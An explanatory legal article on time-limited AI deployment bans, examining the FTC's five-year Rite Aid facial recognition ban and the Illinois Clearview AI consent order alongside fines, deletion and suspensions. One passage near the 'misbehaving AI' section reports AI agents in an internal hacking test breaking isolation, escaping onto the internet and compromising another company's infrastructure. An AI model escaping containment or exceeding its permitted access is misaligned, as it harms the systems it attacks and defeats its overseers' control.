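# Time-limited deployment bans as a penalty for misusing AI

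## What is a time-limited deployment ban?

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that bars the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. According to the agency's complaint, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without reasonable safeguards, and employees acting on false matches followed, searched and publicly accused customers.

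A time-limited deployment ban is an order that bars a named firm from using or supplying an AI capability until a set date. The firm stays in business, and the technology stays legal for its competitors. The other leading example is the *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc.*, which the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, entered in May 2022. Clearview sells access to a facial recognition database. The American Civil Liberties Union and five other organizations brought the case, rather than a regulator.

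### The five choices in every order

The drafter of a ban must decide whom it binds, what it prohibits, where it applies, how long it lasts, and what conditions must hold before the firm may resume deployment. Two five-year bans can differ greatly on the other four points.

A ban's effect depends partly on whom it binds. A federal injunction reaches the firm it names, that firm's officers, agents and employees, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It does not automatically reach a company that buys the firm. In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1920 settlement that kept the meatpacker Armour out of the grocery trade. Greyhound, a bus company whose subsidiaries ran restaurants and canteens, had bought a majority of Armour's stock, and the government argued that this defeated the point of the settlement. The Court let the purchase stand.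 The settlement barred Armour from owning a food business but not from being owned by one, and its drafters had included "successors and assigns" in a different paragraph but not in the relevant one. On that reasoning, a company that already runs a banned AI system could buy the banned firm and keep running its own system, unless the ban's text prevented this.

An order can bar a technology, a use of it, or a class of customer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how law halts running systems, describes the Rite Aid order as a bar on any facial recognition system in the company's retail stores, pharmacies and online retail platforms. The five-year part of the Clearview order bars the company from selling access to its database to Illinois state and local agencies or to private entities in Illinois, but Clearview keeps the database and may sell access elsewhere. In 2024 the FTC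 barred a use when it stopped Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering services that, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), "likely helped users writing false or misleading product reviews." That description does not cover Rytr's other writing tools.

Geography can cut across the choice of customer. Clearview may still serve federal agencies, even those in Illinois.

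A ban often lasts for a different length of time than the order that imposes it. Solove and Hartzog (2014), two law professors who analyzed the FTC's privacy settlements, found that 86 of 154 orders had components lasting twenty years, and that durations varied even within a single order. One children's website operator had most duties for five years and recordkeeping duties for eight. Reporting and audit duties can therefore last longer than the ban.

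If Rite Aid starts using the technology again, it must have a monitoring program in place for certain uses and must stop if it cannot control the risks. Clearview's five-year restrictions expire under its order without any test of good conduct.

### The law behind the orders

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A firm that disobeys commits contempt of court, and the judge can respond with fines or stricter terms. Perez gives the recent example of Apple, which a court ordered to let app developers link to payment pages outside its store. Apple allowed the links, then charged a commission on the purchases and put a warning screen in front of them. The judge held Apple in contempt and forbade any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a firm can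 be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction whose text doesn't address what the firm did. The answer will matter for AI bans because the people drafting them can't foresee every product a firm might build in five years.

Somebody also has to bring the contempt case. The U.S. Supreme Court gave great weight to this problem in *United States v. du Pont & Co*, a 1961 ruling that required the chemical company du Pont to sell its General Motors shares rather than just restricting how it used them. The Court reasoned that under an injunction the government would have to start proceedings and prove a breach, which could take years, and that no injunction could list in advance all the ways of exerting improper influence.

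A consent order is a settlement that a court or agency enters as a binding order, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. In the FTC's version, the firm signs an agreement without admitting liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to have a court review it (FTC, 2025). The agency then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final.

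The FTC's main authority is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. These tests are not limited to particular technologies, so the agency can apply them to an AI camera system in a pharmacy. It can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction, as it did with Rite Aid.

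Section 5 of the FTC Act is weak against a first offense because, as Solove and Hartzog point out, the FTC has no general authority to fine firms for breaking it. A firm that breaches a court order, however, can be held in contempt, and one that breaches the FTC's own final order faces a civil penalty for each violation, which was up to $16,000 in 2014 and rises with inflation. A consent order therefore turns a broad duty not to be unfair into a specific duty backed by penalties.

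The Clearview case rested on a much more specific statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA. A private firm must inform people in writing and obtain their written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and it may not sell or profit from such data. A person aggrieved by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher, and the court can also issue an injunction. Since 2024, repeated scans of one person by the same method have counted as a single violation, which limits damages but doesn't affect the court's power to issue an injunction.

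### Why most bans are settlements

Both leading bans were negotiated, and the FTC normally resolves cases this way. Of the 154 privacy complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, all but six had an accompanying settlement. By 2014, only one of the agency's Section 5 privacy cases had produced a judicial opinion.

Firms have good reasons to settle. Fighting the charges costs money, a first violation usually carries no fine, and a settlement lets the firm keep denying the charges. Rite Aid told reporters that "we fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations," according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban*. It added that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, so it presumably gave up little by agreeing to the ban. Settling also saves the FTC staff time, and the agency tends to choose cases it would probably win. David Vladeck, a former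 head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case to the commissioners.

Negotiation shapes the terms of these orders. In *Armour*, the U.S. Supreme Court described a consent decree as a compromise that reflects each side's bargaining power and skill. It therefore told judges to interpret a decree within its "four corners," without filling gaps from what one side had hoped to achieve. The parties can also agree to restrictions that the underlying law doesn't require. Clearview agreed to refuse private customers in Illinois for five years, even where BIPA would have permitted the sale. Neither ban, then, shows that a judge would have imposed the same terms after a trial.

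A settled ban has little value as precedent. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *du Pont* that the circumstances of negotiated decrees are too different for anyone to cite them persuasively in a contested case. A law firm writing on JD Supra drew a similar conclusion from a data security case against the hotel company Wyndham, that the FTC could not prove unfairness just by showing that Wyndham fell short of standards in other firms' settlements. The agency can sometimes seek penalties from companies outside the case that knowingly copy a practice it has condemned, but according to the FTC's memo, this applies only to practices condemned in a litigated administrative proceeding, so the Rite Aid settlement doesn't let the agency seek such penalties from other retailers.

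Lawyers still study these orders because they indicate what the agency will pursue next. One privacy lawyer told Solove and Hartzog that he reads every FTC consent order as soon as it appears. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) presented the Rite Aid settlement as a warning to companies that use AI, and quoted a hope that industry would treat the order as "a baseline."

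That kind of influence depends on the agency's leaders not changing their position. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr because it concluded that the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The reversal followed a White House plan that directed the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains. Such reversals have been unusual. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* counts perhaps one or two others that the agency made on its own initiative in two decades.

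### How the ban differs from other measures

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, groups usage bans with fines and prosecution as formal penalties. A ban may fairly be called a penalty from the firm's point of view, but US courts are wary of using civil relief to punish. In *du Pont*, an antitrust case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that such relief "must not be punitive," although it may hurt the defendant badly if nothing milder would work. If the same principle governs AI cases, the official reason for a ban must be to prevent repeated misuse. A fixed term fits that reason only partly, and otherwise resembles a criminal sentence, because a technology such as facial recognition does not become safer on the day a five-year ban ends.

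A fine takes money from a company but lets it keep using the capability. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then the FTC's largest privacy fine, over its bypassing of privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. Its revenue the year before had been $37.9 billion. A permanent ban removes the capability, or a market for it, with no end date. Clearview's order also permanently bars it from giving most private customers anywhere in the United States access to its database, unless the law changes to allow it.

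Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, aims to take away what the firm gained from the misuse. In 2021, the FTC ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' face data. The Rite Aid order combines deletion with a ban, since a firm that only has to delete its model can build a new one with lawfully collected data, and a ban alone would leave the old model in place.

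Under a suspension until repair, a system stays out of use until its operator shows that the fault is fixed, with no end date set in advance. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and lifted the general prohibition in November 2020, once they had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying. Boeing could shorten the grounding by fixing the aircraft faster, whereas a firm under a five-year ban gains no time by repairing its system in the first year. A fixed-term ban also ends whether or not the system has been repaired, which is the reason to attach conditions to later use.

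Finally, a general law forbids a practice to everyone it covers, whether or not they have done anything wrong. BIPA's rule against selling biometric data applies to private firms that have never broken it. Adding a time limit does not turn a general prohibition into a penalty. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the measure as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters." According to Perez, the court objected that officials had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. An order against one firm for its own conduct largely avoids this objection.

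| Measure | Example | Main purpose | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Google, 2012 | Punishing | Payment |
| Time-limited ban | Rite Aid, 2024 | Preventing repetition, with an element of punishing | A set date, with conditions on later use |
| Permanent ban | Clearview AI's private customers, 2022 | Preventing repetition | A change in the law |
| Model deletion | Everalbum, 2021 | Removing gains | Completed deletion |
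| Suspension until repair | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Buying time for repair | Proof of the fix |
| General law | BIPA's rule against selling biometric data | Preventing the practice by any private firm it covers | Repeal or amendment |

### Two meanings of "misbehaving AI"

People use "misbehaving AI" both for a firm that uses a system badly and for a system that acts against its operator's instructions. Rite Aid's software made many errors, but it was doing the job Rite Aid had given it, and the FTC faulted the company for failing to test and monitor the software and train its staff. The Clearview plaintiffs likewise objected to what the company did with people's faces.

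An incident in July 2026 is an example of the other meaning. Perez reports that during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, some 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Suspensions until repair are closer precedents for this than the Rite Aid and Clearview bans. Examples are the grounding of the 737 MAX and California's suspension of the driverless taxi company Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators addressed those orders to the people and companies operating the machines, and would have to do the same with a fixed-term ban after an AI agent's escape.

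## What did the FTC's order against Rite Aid prohibit?

The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition on its customers for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos it had collected, and it set conditions on any later use of similar technology. The FTC (2023) described the conduct behind these terms in a complaint filed with the proposed settlement, but no court ruled on the allegations.

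### How the system worked

Rite Aid got its software from two outside vendors, which ran it at the company's direction, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The company built a database of "persons of interest," mainly people it believed had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores. It trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and the database grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Each entry had a photo, along with the person's name, year of birth and supposed offense if staff knew them. Many of the photos were poor. Staff took them from security camera footage or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license or a picture on a video monitor. Rite Aid generally kept the photos indefinitely.

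Cameras then photographed customers as they came in or moved around the store. The software compared each face with the database and gave any possible match a confidence score. If the score was above a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones with both photos and an instruction. They generally didn't see the score, so they had to judge by eye whether a match was strong or marginal. Most database entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify," which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

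Rite Aid told employees to act on a match only if they believed it was correct, and to check it by calling out the name on file, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. When the instruction was to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

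Customers had little chance to object to the system itself because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC argued that using facial recognition without reasonable precautions was an unfair practice under Section 5. It did not argue that shops may never use the technology. It faulted Rite Aid for its lack of testing, training and monitoring, and for failing to consider the risk of misidentification or keep poor photos out of the database.

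The FTC's complaint suggests that Rite Aid hardly thought about errors. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance." The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid never asked that vendor whether anyone had tested the product. When Rite Aid switched to a second vendor, it again neither sought nor received evidence of accuracy. Its policy called for one or two hours of training, but the materials mostly covered navigating the website and app and adding people to the database. In nearly all cases, Rite Aid had no record that employees had taken the training.

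Nobody knows how often the software was wrong, because Rite Aid didn't keep track. Its second system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match," but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. They still recorded thousands of false matches. The FTC also cited the locations of alerts as indirect evidence of errors. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had created the entry. More than 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one individual could not plausibly have caused both. One entry set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores within five days.

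A Bronx store created another entry in May 2020. By July, it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. They were nearly 5 percent of all the system's alerts during those weeks, which implies a total of more than 20,000. The figures are good evidence that the system made thousands of errors, but they don't give an error rate.

The allegations about race rest partly on where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Customers in Black, Asian and Latino areas were therefore more likely to have their faces scanned. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and alerts with low scores were more likely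 to be wrong. The complaint describes the same pattern for entries with typically feminine names.

The FTC said more directly in its press release that false positives were more likely in stores in Black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference from the scores, although the complaint contains no count of false matches by area.

### The order Rite Aid was already under

The second charge stemmed from an earlier FTC case over discarded records. Between 2006 and 2008, television stations and other media found pharmacy labels and job applications in open dumpsters used by Rite Aid pharmacies in at least seven cities. Rite Aid settled the case in 2010. It agreed to run an information security program, choose suppliers that could protect personal data, write security terms into their contracts, keep records of all this, and have an independent professional assess the program every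 two years.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid had been breaching that order since at least 2017. It had given personal information to more than 420 suppliers since then. Many times, it checked their security by phone or in meetings and kept no supporting documents, even for suppliers it considered high risk. One independent assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had reported one of these problems to the company by January 2020, and another, the consultancy Protiviti, reported several more two years later.

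The complaint sought only an injunction and unspecified additional relief for this breach, and did not specifically request civil penalties. Rite Aid's bankruptcy filing two months earlier may be part of the reason.

The 2010 order, which settled a case about material thrown in dumpsters, also gave the FTC a legal way to impose the new restrictions. In a settlement that Judge Kelley B. Hodge entered on February 26, 2024, Rite Aid agreed to let the agency reopen and replace the old order. The agency did so on March 5 in *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites the draft of that replacement order as the source of the five-year ban. Breaching the ban would expose Rite Aid to the penalties for violating a final FTC order. The five years end in early 2029, whether counted from the settlement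 or the replacement order.

### Which systems the ban covered

The FTC described the scope of the ban in two ways. In its press release, it described a ban on facial recognition "for surveillance purposes," but in its guidance for businesses it wrote "security or surveillance purposes." The difference could matter to a retailer, which might argue that using cameras to identify known shoplifters is security rather than surveillance.

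The ban applies to any "Facial Recognition or Analysis System," a term quoted by Inside Privacy, but the order's definitions limit the ban by purpose. *Your Face Says It All*, from the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, quotes the order as defining such a system as a kind of "Automated Biometric Security or Surveillance System." According to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, that wider category covers machine-based systems that analyze or use biometric information about individual consumers for a security or surveillance purpose.

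The ban is therefore a little broader than the press release suggests, but it doesn't cover all facial recognition. It would presumably allow a website feature that let customers try on makeup using their own photos. The complaint mentions that one of the vendors had contracted to supply other biometric technology for Rite Aid's distribution centers, but the ban doesn't seem to cover warehouses, because it applies to places where the company sells to the public.

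The wider category includes biometric security systems that don't analyze faces, but the ban does not cover them. Rite Aid could have installed one during the five years if it met the order's other conditions.

### Deletion

The order gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete or destroy its photos and videos of consumers (The HIPAA Journal). This covered images "used or collected in connection with the operation of" a facial recognition system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived even partly from them (Mintz, 2024). Rite Aid then had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing (Hogan Lovells, *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*).

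Rite Aid also had to identify the third parties that had received the images or anything derived from them, instruct them to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. This requirement may have mattered most for the models, since the vendors had supplied and operated the software. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for government entities, so Rite Aid did not have to ask the police to delete customer photos it had given them.

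### Conditions on later use

Rite Aid must have the monitoring program in place before it resumes facial recognition after the ban, and whenever it uses other biometric security systems. The program's requirements correspond closely to the failures alleged in the complaint. Before deployment, the company must assess in writing how false matches could harm consumers physically, financially, emotionally or in their reputation, and whether the harm would fall more heavily on people of a particular race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability. It must put a qualified employee in charge, train staff, test the system and document its safeguards. Each year it must repeat the assessment and report to its board or senior executives.

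Two of the conditions can stop a system altogether. According to Baker Botts, Rite Aid may not deploy a system or keep it running without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that it is accurate. The company must also shut a system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies are contributing to a risk of harm, according to the FTC's guidance. Neither condition depends on the five-year date. They resemble a suspension that lasts until the system is fixed, except that Rite Aid is the first to judge its own system.

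The order would also require Rite Aid to disclose any biometric surveillance through clear notices in its stores and online, and to send written notice to anyone it added to a database or took certain actions against because of an alert. Rite Aid would have to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. It could keep biometric information for no more than five years, with some exceptions.

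Several duties applied whether or not Rite Aid ever used biometrics again. It had to run a new information security program, with an outside assessment every two years, and its chief executive had to certify to the FTC every year that the company was complying with the order. According to Baker Botts, the order lasts at least twenty years, so these duties continue for at least fifteen years after the ban ends.

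The outside assessments cover only information security. The company evaluates its own biometric program and reports to its own leadership. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted for the settlement, seems to have had this difference in mind for future cases. In a statement that Morrison Foerster quotes, he warned that companies breaking the law with such systems "should be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor."

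### Why five years?

Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, so the FTC had to explain why it still needed an injunction. It alleged in its complaint that the company stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent, still ran pharmacies, and kept "the means, ability, and incentive" to start again. This is a sensible argument for some restriction on future use, but it doesn't establish how long the restriction should last.

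The FTC didn't explain in its press release or its guidance for businesses why it chose a five-year ban. The length doesn't obviously follow from the facts, since the agency alleged at least seven years of unlawful use. Five years may be what the two sides could agree on.

The passages that law firms quote from Bedoya's statement are about what companies should do when they use these systems. "Biased face surveillance hurts people," Bedoya wrote, and called the order a baseline for "a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program." That praise fits the monitoring program much better than the ban. Bedoya described the case as part of a broader trend of algorithmic unfairness that also included résumé screening, advertising and pricing. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reports that Bedoya also urged legislators who want stronger protection against biometric surveillance to write it into law.

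The FTC explained itself a little more in a later case. In January 2026 it finalized an order that bars General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary for five years from giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile information about people for uses such as insurance. The agency alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process to enroll drivers in its Smart Driver feature and had sold their location and driving data without their consent. *In the Matter of General Motors LLC* defines the data to include precise location, hard braking, speeding, seat belt use and late-night driving.

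The GM order bans sending data to one class of recipient, so it only loosely resembles the Rite Aid ban. GM may keep collecting the data with drivers' consent and can use it for other purposes. Otherwise the two orders are similar. Both combine a five-year prohibition with deletion and with duties that last about twenty years, and both set a condition that applies after the prohibition ends, which in GM's case is the driver's express consent. GM had also already stopped the practice at issue, having discontinued Smart Driver before the order became final, according to the car website CarPro.

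Two trade groups, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, asked the FTC to remove the GM ban, arguing that it would hurt consumers and limit competition in insurance priced by driving behavior. The FTC (2026) replied that "the five-year ban is appropriate given Respondents' misrepresentations," and that drivers could still send their data directly to insurers through phone apps and plug-in devices. In its press release, the FTC called the ban "fencing-in relief," a term for restrictions that go beyond the original violation to keep a firm from repeating it. This explains why the FTC wanted a ban, but the agency again gave no reason for choosing five years.

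The GM order is also some evidence that such bans can survive a change of government. The FTC proposed it in the last days of the Biden administration, and a Republican-led commission left it intact a year later (Swift, 2026), a few weeks after setting aside the Rytr order.

### What happened to Rite Aid

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy on October 15, 2023. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but the FTC relied on an exception for agencies enforcing regulatory law. The settlement needed approval from both the bankruptcy court and the federal district court.

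The company left bankruptcy in September 2024, but some of its stores still had bare shelves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It filed again in May 2025 and announced that it would close or sell all of its stores, which then numbered about 1,000, down from about 4,900 in 2010. The last ones closed on October 3, 2025 (WABC-TV, *Rite Aid closes the last of its stores on Friday*, 2025). The ban had applied to a working pharmacy chain for about nineteen months, less than a third of its term.

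The order still formally binds Rite Aid for as long as the company legally exists, but the company has no stores left where it could violate the ban. After the closures, its website offered little more than a way to request pharmacy records or find another drugstore (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

Unless a court or the FTC decides otherwise, the ban on facial recognition probably does not apply to the chains that bought Rite Aid's pharmacy assets. CVS, Walgreens, Albertsons, Kroger and Giant Eagle bought such assets from more than 1,000 stores, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores* (2025). The 2010 order applied to Rite Aid's "successors and assigns," and the GM order uses the same phrase. Even if the 2024 order does too, a chain that buys a closing store's pharmacy business is not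 obviously a successor to the company that ran the store.

The deletion clause probably protected Rite Aid's former customers better. Its 45-day deadline passed in April 2024, more than a year before the company's second bankruptcy. If Rite Aid complied, it had no database of suspected shoplifters left to sell.

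## What did the Illinois order against Clearview AI prohibit?

The Illinois order mostly prohibits Clearview AI from serving certain customers, because the company sells facial recognition, whereas Rite Aid used it in its own stores. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its co-plaintiffs negotiated one permanent ban and two five-year bans, each covering different customers.

### What Clearview sold

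Clearview runs "a search engine for faces," as Judge Hamilton wrote in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a federal appeals court opinion. The company copies photos from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector," a description of its geometry. A customer uploads a photo of an unknown person and gets back other photos of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, relationships, politics or religion.

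Clearview's database held three billion images by about the start of 2020 and ten billion by October 2021, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in the same case. Clearview's customers were mainly law enforcement agencies and retailers. In its complaint, the ACLU (2020) cited news reports that people at 2,228 companies, police agencies and other institutions had run nearly 500,000 searches by February 2020. Business Insider reported that thousands of police officers had used free trials without their departments' knowledge.

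### Why the ACLU could sue

BIPA doesn't name an agency to enforce it, so it relies on private lawsuits. The ACLU and its co-plaintiffs filed theirs in May 2020, four months after the New York Times revealed what Clearview was doing. The groups sued on behalf of their members, clients and program participants, who included survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. These people have particular reason to fear strangers identifying them from a photo.

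The plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had scanned the faces of Illinois residents without the notice and written consent that BIPA requires. They sought an injunction rather than damages, asking that Clearview delete those scans and stop making new ones. That was probably a sensible choice, since a mediator in a separate class action concluded that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

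Clearview argued that BIPA didn't cover its faceprints. The statute excludes photographs but includes scans of face geometry, and the judge rejected the argument. By then Clearview's lawyers had essentially abandoned it, according to Law Street Media's *Judge: Clearview AI Cannot Use First Amendment as Defense in ACLU's Privacy Suit*.

### The First Amendment defense

Clearview's more serious defense was that it had a constitutional right to analyze public photos. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law restricting speech must be the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass that test. A First Amendment clinic at Duke Law School and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer supported Clearview. The ACLU answered that making a faceprint is conduct, not speech. It compared the process to extracting a DNA profile from a discarded water bottle,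 which is different from forwarding someone's photo.

In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson held that faceprinting "involves expression and its predicates" and so deserves some protection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) agreed on this point, though it supported the ACLU's side. But because BIPA applies regardless of what message a company wants to express, the judge used intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny. It requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The judge found that BIPA passed because of Illinois's interest in protecting its residents' privacy and security. The law firm Willkie (2021) reports that the judge also described one of Clearview's arguments as essentially "too big to comply."

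A federal judge rejected the same defense in the class action six months later, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022). Both judges allowed the cases to continue without deciding whether Clearview had broken the law.

### The order, paragraph by paragraph

The order of May 11, 2022 has nine numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 adopts the definitions in the settlement agreement.

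Paragraph 2 permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals anywhere in the United States paid or free access to the database, except where BIPA would allow it. BIPA allows access that meets its consent rules, which is hardly practical with billions of scraped photos, and it exempts financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law and contractors working for state or local government. The paragraph also bars access for government employees acting outside their official capacity, to stop police officers from signing up for trials on their own.

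Under the order, Clearview must follow Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) even when it deals with a store in Texas. The plaintiffs might not have won that requirement at trial. In the class action, Hamilton wrote that BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction because only the Illinois residents had brought claims under it.

Under paragraph 3, the permanent bar ends if a change in BIPA or other law would permit the sales it forbids. Clearview may then ask the Circuit Court of Cook County to dissolve the bar, and the plaintiffs may object. But the court also wrote that the bar "will no longer be applicable" after such a change, so it isn't clear that Clearview would have to wait for a judge. A federal privacy law that overrode state biometric laws might end the bar. The 2024 amendment to BIPA presumably didn't, since it only limited damages. The amendment still weakened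 the statute considerably, because a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the lower damages apply even to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

The five-year bars in paragraphs 4 and 5 go further than BIPA. Paragraph 4 covers Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, and contractors working for them in Illinois. BIPA doesn't apply to government agencies or to a contractor "when working for" one, and Clearview maintains that this exemption makes its police business lawful. If that is right, only the order prevents Clearview from selling to the Chicago police. Paragraph 5 covers private entities located in Illinois, including financial institutions that BIPA exempts. It also closes a possible gap by barring access for individual employees of Illinois agencies,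 on or off duty.

Paragraph 6 lists what remains lawful. Clearview may work for federal agencies, including in Illinois, for state and local agencies outside Illinois, and for contractors of any of these agencies. It may also use the database internally in connection with that work, such as for testing.

The table shows how these paragraphs apply to different customers, assuming that BIPA's exemptions cover both banks and Clearview's police business and that the law doesn't change.

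| Customer | May Clearview grant access before May 11, 2027? | And afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Store outside Illinois | No | No |
| Bank outside Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| Bank in Illinois | No | Yes |
| Police in Illinois | No | Yes |
| Police in another state | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agency in Illinois | Yes | Yes |

In the last three paragraphs of the order, the judge allows only the parties to enforce it (paragraph 7), dismisses the case (paragraph 8), and keeps the court's power to interpret and enforce the settlement (paragraph 9).

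### What else Clearview promised

The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains several duties that the order doesn't spell out. Clearview agreed to delete every facial vector that dated from before it stopped serving private customers. It had to keep those vectors, without using them, until its duty to preserve evidence for other lawsuits ended. The deletion clause had little effect on what the product could do, because Clearview could recreate the vectors while operating under a BIPA exemption, and the plaintiffs acknowledged that it would or already had.

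The order lets Illinois residents opt out by sending Clearview a form with their photo. Clearview must use the photo to block them from search results, including in searches by the police, and, as far as it can, to avoid collecting more photos of them. It paid $50,000 for online advertising to publicize the form. Clearview also promised to filter out photos from Illinois for five years, but the filter relies on geotags and other location data, so it presumably misses any photo without such data. It also doesn't cover photos of Illinois residents taken and uploaded in other states.

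The agreement binds Clearview's successors, so a buyer of the company would have a harder time escaping the restrictions than Greyhound did when it bought Armour.

### Who can enforce the order

Only the six plaintiffs can ask the court to enforce the order. Each can do so on its own, and Clearview gave up the right to argue that they lack standing. An Illinois resident who discovered that a local police department was using Clearview could not ask the judge to enforce the order, and neither could the state's attorney general unless the law gave that office separate power.

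The advantage of private enforcement over FTC enforcement is that a new administration can't set the order aside the way the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. But the plaintiffs have to find a violation before they can act on it, and the order doesn't require Clearview to file compliance reports, disclose its customers or accept an audit. The plaintiffs do have extra leverage, because their promise not to sue Clearview again over the same practices depends on its compliance.

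The settlement also affected people who had no part in it. Hamilton wrote that it "blunted" the strongest claims for an injunction in the class action on behalf of people in Clearview's database. Their lawyers then negotiated a 23 percent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, but no new limits on its business. A bipartisan coalition of states objected that the deal was unfair without an injunction and that Clearview should at least let everyone opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of the deal because nobody had separately represented people outside four favored states, but it did not accept that the lack of an injunction was a flaw. People in most of the country therefore benefit from the ACLU's permanent bar but cannot enforce it.

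### Did the settlement change Clearview's business?

The plaintiffs called the settlement a major victory. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* quotes ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler, who argued that the settlement showed strong privacy laws "can provide real protections against abuse" and urged other states to pass them. The nationwide bar is the best evidence for this view. Retailers had been among Clearview's main customers, and the settlement closed most of that market to the company with no end date.

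Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for Clearview, said in a company press statement that the settlement "does not require any material change in the company's business model." Clearview had already stopped selling to private customers, and it wasn't serving the Illinois police. It had ended its two-year, $49,875 contract with the Chicago police on May 1, 2020, four weeks before the ACLU sued, according to the Daily Herald's *Chicago police drop Clearview facial recognition technology*. Clearview had required employers' approval for police trials since March 2020. In June 2021 it had agreed, in the class action, to stop distributing Illinois residents' biometric identifiers.

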